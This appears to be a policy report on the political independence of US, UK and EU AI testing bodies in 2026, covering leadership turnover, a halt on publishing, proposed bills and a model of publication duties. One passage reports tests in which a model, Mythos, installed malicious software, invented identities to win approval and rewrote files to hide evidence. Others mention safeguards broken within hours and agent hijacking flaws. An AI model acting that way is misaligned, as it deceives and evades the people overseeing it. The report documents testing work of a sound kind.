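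Chris Fall took over within about a week. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and the Commerce Department praised his "scientific leadership", according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. He resigned after three months, and the department confirmed it on 20 July without giving a reason. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. This is plausible, because the department had needed a replacement quickly. But the department would also have had reason to say this if Fall had left in frustration, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true.

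Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting head since then. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director two weeks earlier, so he also runs a much larger institute. His legal position is no weaker than a permanent head's would be, because neither post is protected. But a part-time head has less opportunity to resist the White House over a particular report, and less reason to, since he also has to defend the budget for the rest of the institute.

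### The order of 2 June and the request to stop publishing

In May the centre announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The announcement then disappeared from the centre's website, and the Commerce Department gave no explanation. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order.

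Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out using the testing framework to require a licence or permit for a new model.

Within about a week, administration officials asked the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The Journal's sources said one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advised the president on cybersecurity. A White House spokeswoman praised his work and said the whole administration was cooperating. In her published remarks, she neither confirmed nor denied the request.

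The Journal's story gives two explanations, one of which is national security. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and a government might reasonably want to control what it reveals about them. This would justify withholding details of an unfixed flaw, but it is a weaker argument for a general halt. Britain's institute published its results for Mythos in April and May, so a close ally thought it safe to release a summary. The American testers may have known something more sensitive, but they could have left that out of a summary.

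The other explanation is that the officials who wanted silence were seeking control of the testing and did not object to any result. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted security officials to have more say in testing. Some of their colleagues resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum published in the same week discussed AI threats and named security officials, but left the centre out. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, which included the Commerce Department but not the centre.

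Rivalry explains the pattern better than secrecy, because a wish for secrecy would not explain leaving the centre out of work that is itself secret. But both explanations come from people inside the dispute, and an official who loses a struggle over responsibilities is likely to describe it as one. Officials could also have had both motives. Neither motive is politicization in the strict sense, since neither requires anyone to want a different finding, but the public loses the reports in either case.

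### What appeared after the request

The centre released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, more than a month after officials asked it to stop, so the halt had at least one exception. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which makes it unlikely that a report on an American model had followed.

This is only one report, and there are innocent reasons for treating it differently. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so the centre had no developer's secrets to protect and no access agreement to follow. It has to consider both when it reports on an unreleased American model.

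The timing also suited the executive. That month the administration was looking for ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models and weighing sanctions over allegations that Chinese firms had distilled American models, which means training a new model on an older one's answers. Rovner argues that leaders need published assessments when they have somebody to persuade, and a government about to restrict a foreign product has to persuade customers and allies. However, the report credits GLM-5.2 with some improvement, and officials who wanted a damning report could have got a harsher one. There was also opposition within the president's circle, where David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against using regulation to protect American companies from competition.

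Foreign and domestic models have clearly been treated differently, but the halt did not cause this. Since 2025 the centre's published evaluations have mostly concerned Chinese developers, while faults in American products have tended to become public through the company concerned. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI announced that the centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI said the flaws together let an attacker take control of the agent about half the time. Telling a developer first is normal practice in computer security, but someone who reads only the official reports will see many faults in Chinese models and few in American ones, even if the testers have looked equally hard at both.

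The stated reason for the halt was the work of implementing the June order. The White House finished its testing framework in August but kept the text secret, and Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. Unless some other part of the order remained unfinished, the stated reason no longer applied. Three months later, the centre had still not resumed publishing reports. Officials can easily extend a temporary halt that has no end date, so the statisticians' practice of announcing publication dates in advance would have been useful here.

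### Moving the centre towards the White House

On 12 October the website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA, a Singapore news outlet that relayed the report, the officials would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

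A senior Commerce Department official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already one of its managers when he asked it to stop publishing in June, and his request was more like an instruction from a superior than outside interference. The White House would also have gained its role in the same month that it removed Burns. But the official had a reason to call the arrangement an invitation, because the alternative is that the White House took the centre from his department.

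The Associated Press (AP) described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Outsiders cannot detect an informal reporting line from the rules available to them. The centre formally belongs to an institute with a long record of technical work, and readers may trust its findings for that reason. That trust is partly misplaced if White House policy advisers manage the centre in practice.

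Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money, by placing it closer to the president. But by November the centre had seen little benefit. Its annual budget was still $10 million and it had no permanent head, although it did have a role in the framework for testing models before release.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His organization campaigns on those subjects, but the change of emphasis could still affect what the centre investigates as well as what it publishes, since officials responsible for cyber defence have little reason to ask whether a chatbot gives customers bad advice.

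### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took them offline. Lutnick lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, saying that Anthropic had dealt with the government's national security concerns.

According to Transformer, the centre played only a small part in this, although it was founded to measure the dangers of new models. It seems to have tested one of the models days before the controls took effect, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Politico reported that the early discussions involved Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, a Commerce under secretary and three White House aides, but nobody from the centre. Later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore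 access. Transformer argues that the contest for influence among these people decided the outcome and that the tests hardly mattered. It says the centre was equally marginal when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The public evidence does not establish that officials disregarded the assessment, although it looks that way. Because of the halt on publication, nobody outside the government knows what the tests found or can compare the findings with the decision. The controls would match a finding that the models were dangerous, but officials would have overridden a finding of modest risk.

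Fall had a role in ending the restrictions. Politico reported, according to Financial Express, that he led talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. He was well qualified for the technical side of these talks. But a head of testing who negotiates a model's return to the market then has a stake in the next test coming out well, and his staff know that he does. Kent worried about analysts being used this way, as extra staff for whoever was running the policy.

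Transformer adds that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI. Companies choose what goes into those documents, and the centre may have reported its discoveries in secret, so the comparison is better evidence of the centre's visibility than of its skill. Transformer also says that Washington regards the centre's staff as some of the best technical experts in government.

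The centre's tests also have a more routine use in federal purchasing. The centre has agreed to support the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, in evaluating AI models at the purchasing stage. A model that fails could lose government customers. This influence is less dramatic than a part in export controls, but it rests on a written agreement, so it depends less on which officials are involved.

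### The Super Intelligence Force

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force, chaired by Jay Clayton, started work in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents. The 120 days run out around mid-February 2027. The White House asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Sacks, to assess AI's risks. Sacks has warned that excessive testing of models could slow their release, so the choice of assessor may again affect the findings.

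On 2 December the government published a short assessment of what AI could do to encryption, after AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weaken some systems in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three bodies signed it: the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The testing centre did not sign, but this proves little because codes are the National Security Agency's specialty. The third signatory is more surprising because it is a White House policy office, and Clayton had just become its acting head. Its role is to advise the president on what to do, but by signing it was also certifying how serious the problem was.

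The statement said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presents this as the agency disagreeing with its own government. The two statements are compatible, because spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them years later, so a distant threat may still require quick action. But readers who saw only one of the statements would get very different impressions depending on which one they saw.

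The next day, officials met the companies that had signed the president's voluntary safety accord. The White House's account, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), repeats the reassuring sentence as "the government's assessment" but does not mention the agency's more urgent advice. Under deadlines set at the meeting, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by the end of December, and a committee of its board should have reviewed whether it is keeping to the accord by the end of January. CNA's report mentions no role for the government's testers in checking any of this.

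### Whether anyone altered a finding

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the centre's findings. The Associated Press mentions this only as a fear among critics. None of the unnamed officials who described Burns's removal, the halt on publication or the new reporting line claimed that anyone had rewritten a test result, although several were evidently willing to embarrass the White House.

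The evidence that officials withheld findings is much stronger, and includes the Journal's sources, the centre's silence and the questions from Congress. There is also some evidence, mostly from unnamed sources, that decision-makers gave the tests little weight.

The lack of evidence for altered findings is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders have seen no drafts and, since June, hardly any finished reports. A leak would also not reveal whether testers had adjusted their work to please officials without being told to, for example by choosing a smaller computing budget or writing a gentler summary. The best sign of the centre's independence is the GLM-5.2 report, which was fair to a Chinese model while officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. But that report cannot show how the centre would treat an American company that the president likes or dislikes.

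Congress will soon be able to look for better evidence. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January, their committee chairs can subpoena the centre's unpublished reports, the drafts behind them and any messages about the halt. They have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. They also have a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia to deal with, and some incoming chairs are resisting a special committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

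A subpoena would produce drafts only if the testers kept them. Committee staff would also need the settings and full records of each test. The administration will probably argue much of this material is secret, and some of it will be. Democrats also have an interest in finding interference, so a committee chair's accusation should carry little weight until the committee releases the documents or lets members of both parties inspect them.

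## The British and European bodies, and proposals for stronger protection

UK AISI, the British testing institute, kept publishing after CAISI stopped, although British law protects it no better than American law protects CAISI. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that both bodies lack, but it has had little time to use them.

### Who controls the British institute

UK AISI has no founding statute. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. In a reply reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister praised AI's opportunities and Britain's existing regulators but did not mention the institute. In May 2026 the government announced 37 bills for the new session but, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, mentioned no plans for further AI regulation.

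A prime minister can therefore move the institute by announcement, and Andy Burnham did so within weeks of taking office in July 2026. He broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute, and moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to adopt AI moved there too. The department responsible for getting officials to use AI quickly now also employs the people who look for faults in it. The old department had a similar conflict, because one official was responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

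Grace Carter, who handles government affairs at the software company Elastic, says in SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* that the move gives the institute more direct influence over decisions across government. She is probably right, but closeness to ministers also lets them make their wishes known, as Kent warned.

Henry de Zoete became director of the AI Security Institute in August, replacing an interim head from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). He had worked for a Conservative education secretary and for the campaign to leave the European Union before a Labour government hired him as an AI adviser in March (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026). Since both parties have employed him, he is unlikely to be a partisan choice. But his previous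 job was advising ministers, and Parliament had no vote on his appointment, whereas a Commons committee has one on the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer, so she has advised on policy about risks that her colleagues measure.

The institute is well funded, but its funding is equally unprotected, and a later government could easily cut it. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised another £120 million in October, nearly two years' spending at that rate. This makes shallow tests less likely, since testers can afford large amounts of computing power.

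### The new name and the narrower question

When Rishi Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme (McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

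Kyle insisted in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. That may be true of the testers' work, but it doesn't match what Sunak had promised. There is a good case for the narrower remit, because people who test for biological weapons are not obviously the right judges of political bias, and Kyle's department had other programmes for that. Still, a minister decided on his own which faults the official testers would concentrate on. If their reports don't mention bias, that doesn't mean they looked for it and found none.

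Kyle (2025) also told the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This is a better instruction than the one given to CAISI, which asked for published studies of Chinese models only. But the press release announcing the Institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the department was becoming a partner of a company whose products it was testing.

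### Whether ministers minded the findings

UK AISI has published many findings unfavourable to AI companies. A 2026 New York Times article, reprinted in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported that in another test, Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had told it to do any of this, and the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

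None of this obviously embarrassed the British government. In April, ministers used the institute's first Mythos results in their *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, along with its estimate that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Britain has no major AI developer of its own whose sales a harsh report could reduce. Burnham has also promoted the institute abroad as a reason for other countries to let Britain lead on AI safety.

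Publishing a finding that ministers welcome is almost no evidence that a body is independent. If independent and obedient bodies would each publish such a finding 90% of the time, its publication does not help a reader tell which kind of body published it. Suppose instead that ministers dislike the finding, and that an independent body would still publish it 90% of the time but an obedient one only 10%. Publication would then multiply the odds that the body is independent by nine.

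The institute's 2026 record contains few findings that went against the government's interests or its own. Examples would be a serious fault in a system that the Cabinet Office was about to give to civil servants, or evidence that a much-feared model was fairly harmless, since alarming results bring the institute attention and money. Its caveat that the simulated network Mythos attacked had no active defenders is therefore slightly better evidence of independence than its headline result.

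The best candidate so far for a departure from government policy is a letter de Zoete sent to a Commons committee in September. The policy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is to give no "running commentary" on which models the institute can test. The letter acknowledged that Anthropic had not given the institute its new Mythos 5.1. The press had already reported the lack of access, so the admission did ministers little harm.

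That committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a July request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The institute had just changed both its department and its director, so the cause may have been disorganisation. But because the institute has no legal protection, Parliament is the obvious body outside the executive to scrutinise its work, and it can't do that without meeting the testers.

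The institute also has no duty to publish. According to the same January statement, it only "aims to publish results" where commercial and security concerns allow. On the whole, the record shows that the institute's staff are capable and that no minister has had much reason to silence them, so it does not show what would happen if one did.

### A foreign government's say over access

The pressure on the institute in 2026 came from Washington. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico story summarized in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly asked CAISI to stop publishing in June. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for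 every new frontier model. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the aim was to secure American systems before partners see the models, which is sensible if the review is short.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so the announcement does not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing everything. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

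According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, ministers had spent weeks talking to the US government and the developers to keep this access. The institute therefore depends on ministers for models as well as for money. If it were about to publish harsh criticism of an American company during such talks, a minister would have a respectable reason to ask for a delay, and the testers could think of delaying without being asked.

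### The EU's AI Office and scientific panel

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gets its powers from the AI Act of 2024. It is more than an assessment body, because the Commission can act on its findings. The act applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this category.

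The Commission can compel access in stages, first by demanding documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask for access to the model through the developer's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

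A scientific panel of outside experts advises the office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category but hasn't been placed there. It can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. These rights let outsiders raise questions that the executive might prefer to avoid. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI allows this.

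The act protects the panel's judgment fairly well. Members must be independent of AI developers, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish their interests. But the Commission selects them, and it may decide not to act on an alert and does not have to publish it. It must inform a board of member state representatives before using its powers in response to an alert, which is useful because a number of governments would then know about the case, even if the public did not.

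The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. In December 2026 the system was still too new to have much of a record. Its hardest test will probably be a finding against a large American company. When the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under a different law in December 2025, the US government responded within weeks by barring a former commissioner from the country. Commissioners who expect that kind of reaction may prefer a long private dialogue with a developer to a formal evaluation, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the Commission was being patient or avoiding a conflict.

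The powers also help less before a model's release, when testing is most useful, because they mainly apply to models that developers offer in the EU. A developer can delay its European launch and sell the model elsewhere.

### Bills to put CAISI into law

In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a statutory basis and authorize $20 million a year, double its current budget. The House science committee approved it unanimously. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment to provide it. Transformer reports that a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million. The bill would only authorize the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the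 money each year.

Transformer argues that a statute would insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. The second claim is stronger, because a president could no longer abolish the centre or rewrite its basic tasks by himself. But the bill would in effect let the centre carry on as it does now. The bill would not have saved Collin Burns's job or stopped officials from asking for the halt on publication. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports both a statute and more money. The White House also reportedly planned to attach senior CAISI staff to him and one other official, and a larger centre would be more valuable to whoever directs it.

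Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a broader plan in June, the 269-page draft Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of AI models. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years, so it lost most of its Democratic support. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors split the draft into separate bills and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte still hoped in late November to pass AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill not passed by then has to start again.

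The audit rules are now in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan outlined a new version on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, but that she had not released the text. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic House leadership in January, is drafting a rival testing and audit bill. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

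The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, either for another Commerce office or to become a separate agency within the department. Members of Congress have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War (the renamed Defense Department). They have a good reason, since Commerce exists to promote business. But the other departments have interests of their own, so a move would mostly change which interests the testers are exposed to. The Department of War buys AI for military use, and the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A security department would also find it easier to keep results secret.

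House Republicans have proposed a board that is closer to the accident investigators. Under their ROOT CAUSE Act, it would find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks that use AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no regulatory power and would choose its cases by majority vote under published criteria. These selection rules would make its choice of cases harder to manipulate. However, the board would sit inside the government's cybersecurity agency and examine incidents only after they happen.

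### Auditors, industry and foreign partners

Private auditors would move the testing itself outside the executive. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to use a licensed auditor but not to follow its advice. Such auditors are harder for a president to pressure one by one, though the officials who license them can threaten to revoke their licences.

The larger danger is that a developer will choose a lenient auditor. Suppose each of five auditors has a 70% chance of giving a doubtful model an adverse report. If they judge independently, a developer that can sound out all five before signing a contract has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one that would clear the model. To prevent this, the licensing body could assign auditors, or require developers to disclose every auditor they approached.

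Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI, according to NDTV. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and which most of them must join. No bill before Congress that autumn would have created an AI equivalent. Such a body could hire at industry salaries, and a president could not simply dismiss its staff. But FINRA works under a federal regulator that approves its rules. Without such a regulator, a few AI companies would be judging each other's products, and they might be lenient with one another or act together against a newcomer.

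Evaluators embedded in the companies would see more than any outside tester. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding them, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Both firms have promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that the firms can also limit evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator who works beside the engineers every day faces the same problem that Kent saw with analysts in policy departments. Fixed-term contracts would help, particularly if the evaluator could announce that a company had ended one early.

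Testing by several governments would make it harder for any one of them to suppress a result. Since December 2025 UK AISI has coordinated the international network of government testing bodies, which has ten members, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary said in April 2026 that Britain would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. The institute announced closer cooperation with Australia in May and with Germany in June. These agreements spread skills, but most of the leading models belong to American companies. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States, so other countries could not have tested it, however many worked together.

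The table judges each proposal against CAISI's position in December 2026.

| Proposal | Question | Judgment | People | Release | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Basic tasks set by law | Somewhat better, with twice the money | Easier to recruit, no harder to dismiss | Little change | Still voluntary |
| Great American AI Act draft | Basic tasks set by law | Better, with ten times the money | Still under the Commerce secretary | Little change | Voluntary for CAISI |
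| Moving CAISI to another department | A different department's priorities | Less pressure to help industry, perhaps more to help the new department | A different secretary in charge | Probably worse in a security department | Perhaps better at Energy |
| Licensed private auditors | Set largely by law | At risk if developers choose and pay | Safer from the president, but licences give him a hold | Depends on the final bill | Better, since developers must admit an auditor |
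| Industry-run body | Set by member companies | Weak against shared interests | Outside the president's direct control | Weak unless law requires it | Good if membership is compulsory |
| Embedded evaluators | Set by contract | Best informed, but close to the company | Company can end the contract | Weak if the company has a veto | Deepest, while the company allows it |
| Joint testing by several countries | Harder for one government to slant | Better if teams judge separately | No single government can dismiss everyone | Better if each may publish alone | Still depends on the companies and Washington |

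No proposal is strong in every column, so a sensible design would combine several. The American plans protect release least. Congress could fill that gap by requiring publication, but this would have a drawback.

### A duty to publish and the willingness to share

Companies let governments test their models partly because they learn about faults privately and can fix them. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that developers try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. If the testers had to publish everything, some developers might stop sharing the models they were most worried about.

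The earlier example of a body that tests 1,000 models shows when this would matter. Of those models, 200 are dangerous, and the body detects 90% of the dangerous models it tests. Suppose developers fix 60% of the dangers it reports privately, and 90% of those it makes public, because customers are watching. If developers submit every model, private reports lead to 108 fixes and public ones to 162. But if a duty to publish leads developers to hold back half of the dangerous models, the body detects only 90 and developers fix 81 of them, so the public learns more but is less safe than it would be with private reports.

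Let s be the share of dangerous models that developers still submit once the duty exists. Publication leads to more fixes if

s > (share fixed after a private report) / (share fixed after a public report).

Here the right-hand side is 0.6/0.9, so developers have to keep submitting at least two-thirds of the dangerous models. If they already fixed 85% of the dangers in response to private reports, the minimum share would rise to 94%, and even a few withdrawals would do harm. The case for publication is therefore strongest when developers are reluctant to fix a danger, perhaps because the ability that helps an attacker also helps sell the product. Publication also lets customers and legislators avoid a dangerous model that nobody has fixed, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

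Congress could make withdrawal less attractive by having the testers publish a list of the models that developers refused to submit. If 200 of 1,000 models were dangerous, and developers withheld half of those and, to protect trade secrets, a tenth of the 800 safe ones, the list would contain 100 dangerous models and 80 safe ones. A listed model would then have a 56% chance of being dangerous, compared with 20% for all models. Many developers would rather take the test than have customers see their model on the list.

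The British experience suggests that developers tolerate a good deal of unfavourable publicity. UK AISI published unflattering results about OpenAI's models and still got to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The one clear refusal of access, over Mythos 5.1, followed American restrictions, and no one has said that an embarrassing report caused it. But UK AISI decides case by case what to publish, so developers have been able to object. They might behave differently if the law gave them no chance to object.

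Compulsory access would remove most of the problem, since a developer could no longer avoid a published finding by refusing to take part. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, power over companies would weaken an American body's legal case for protection from the president. Congress could get round this by having a regulator under the president order developers to submit their models, and a separate board with no power over anyone test them and publish the results. The president could still prevent a test by telling the regulator not to order a model's submission, but the board could publish a list of the models it had asked for and not received.
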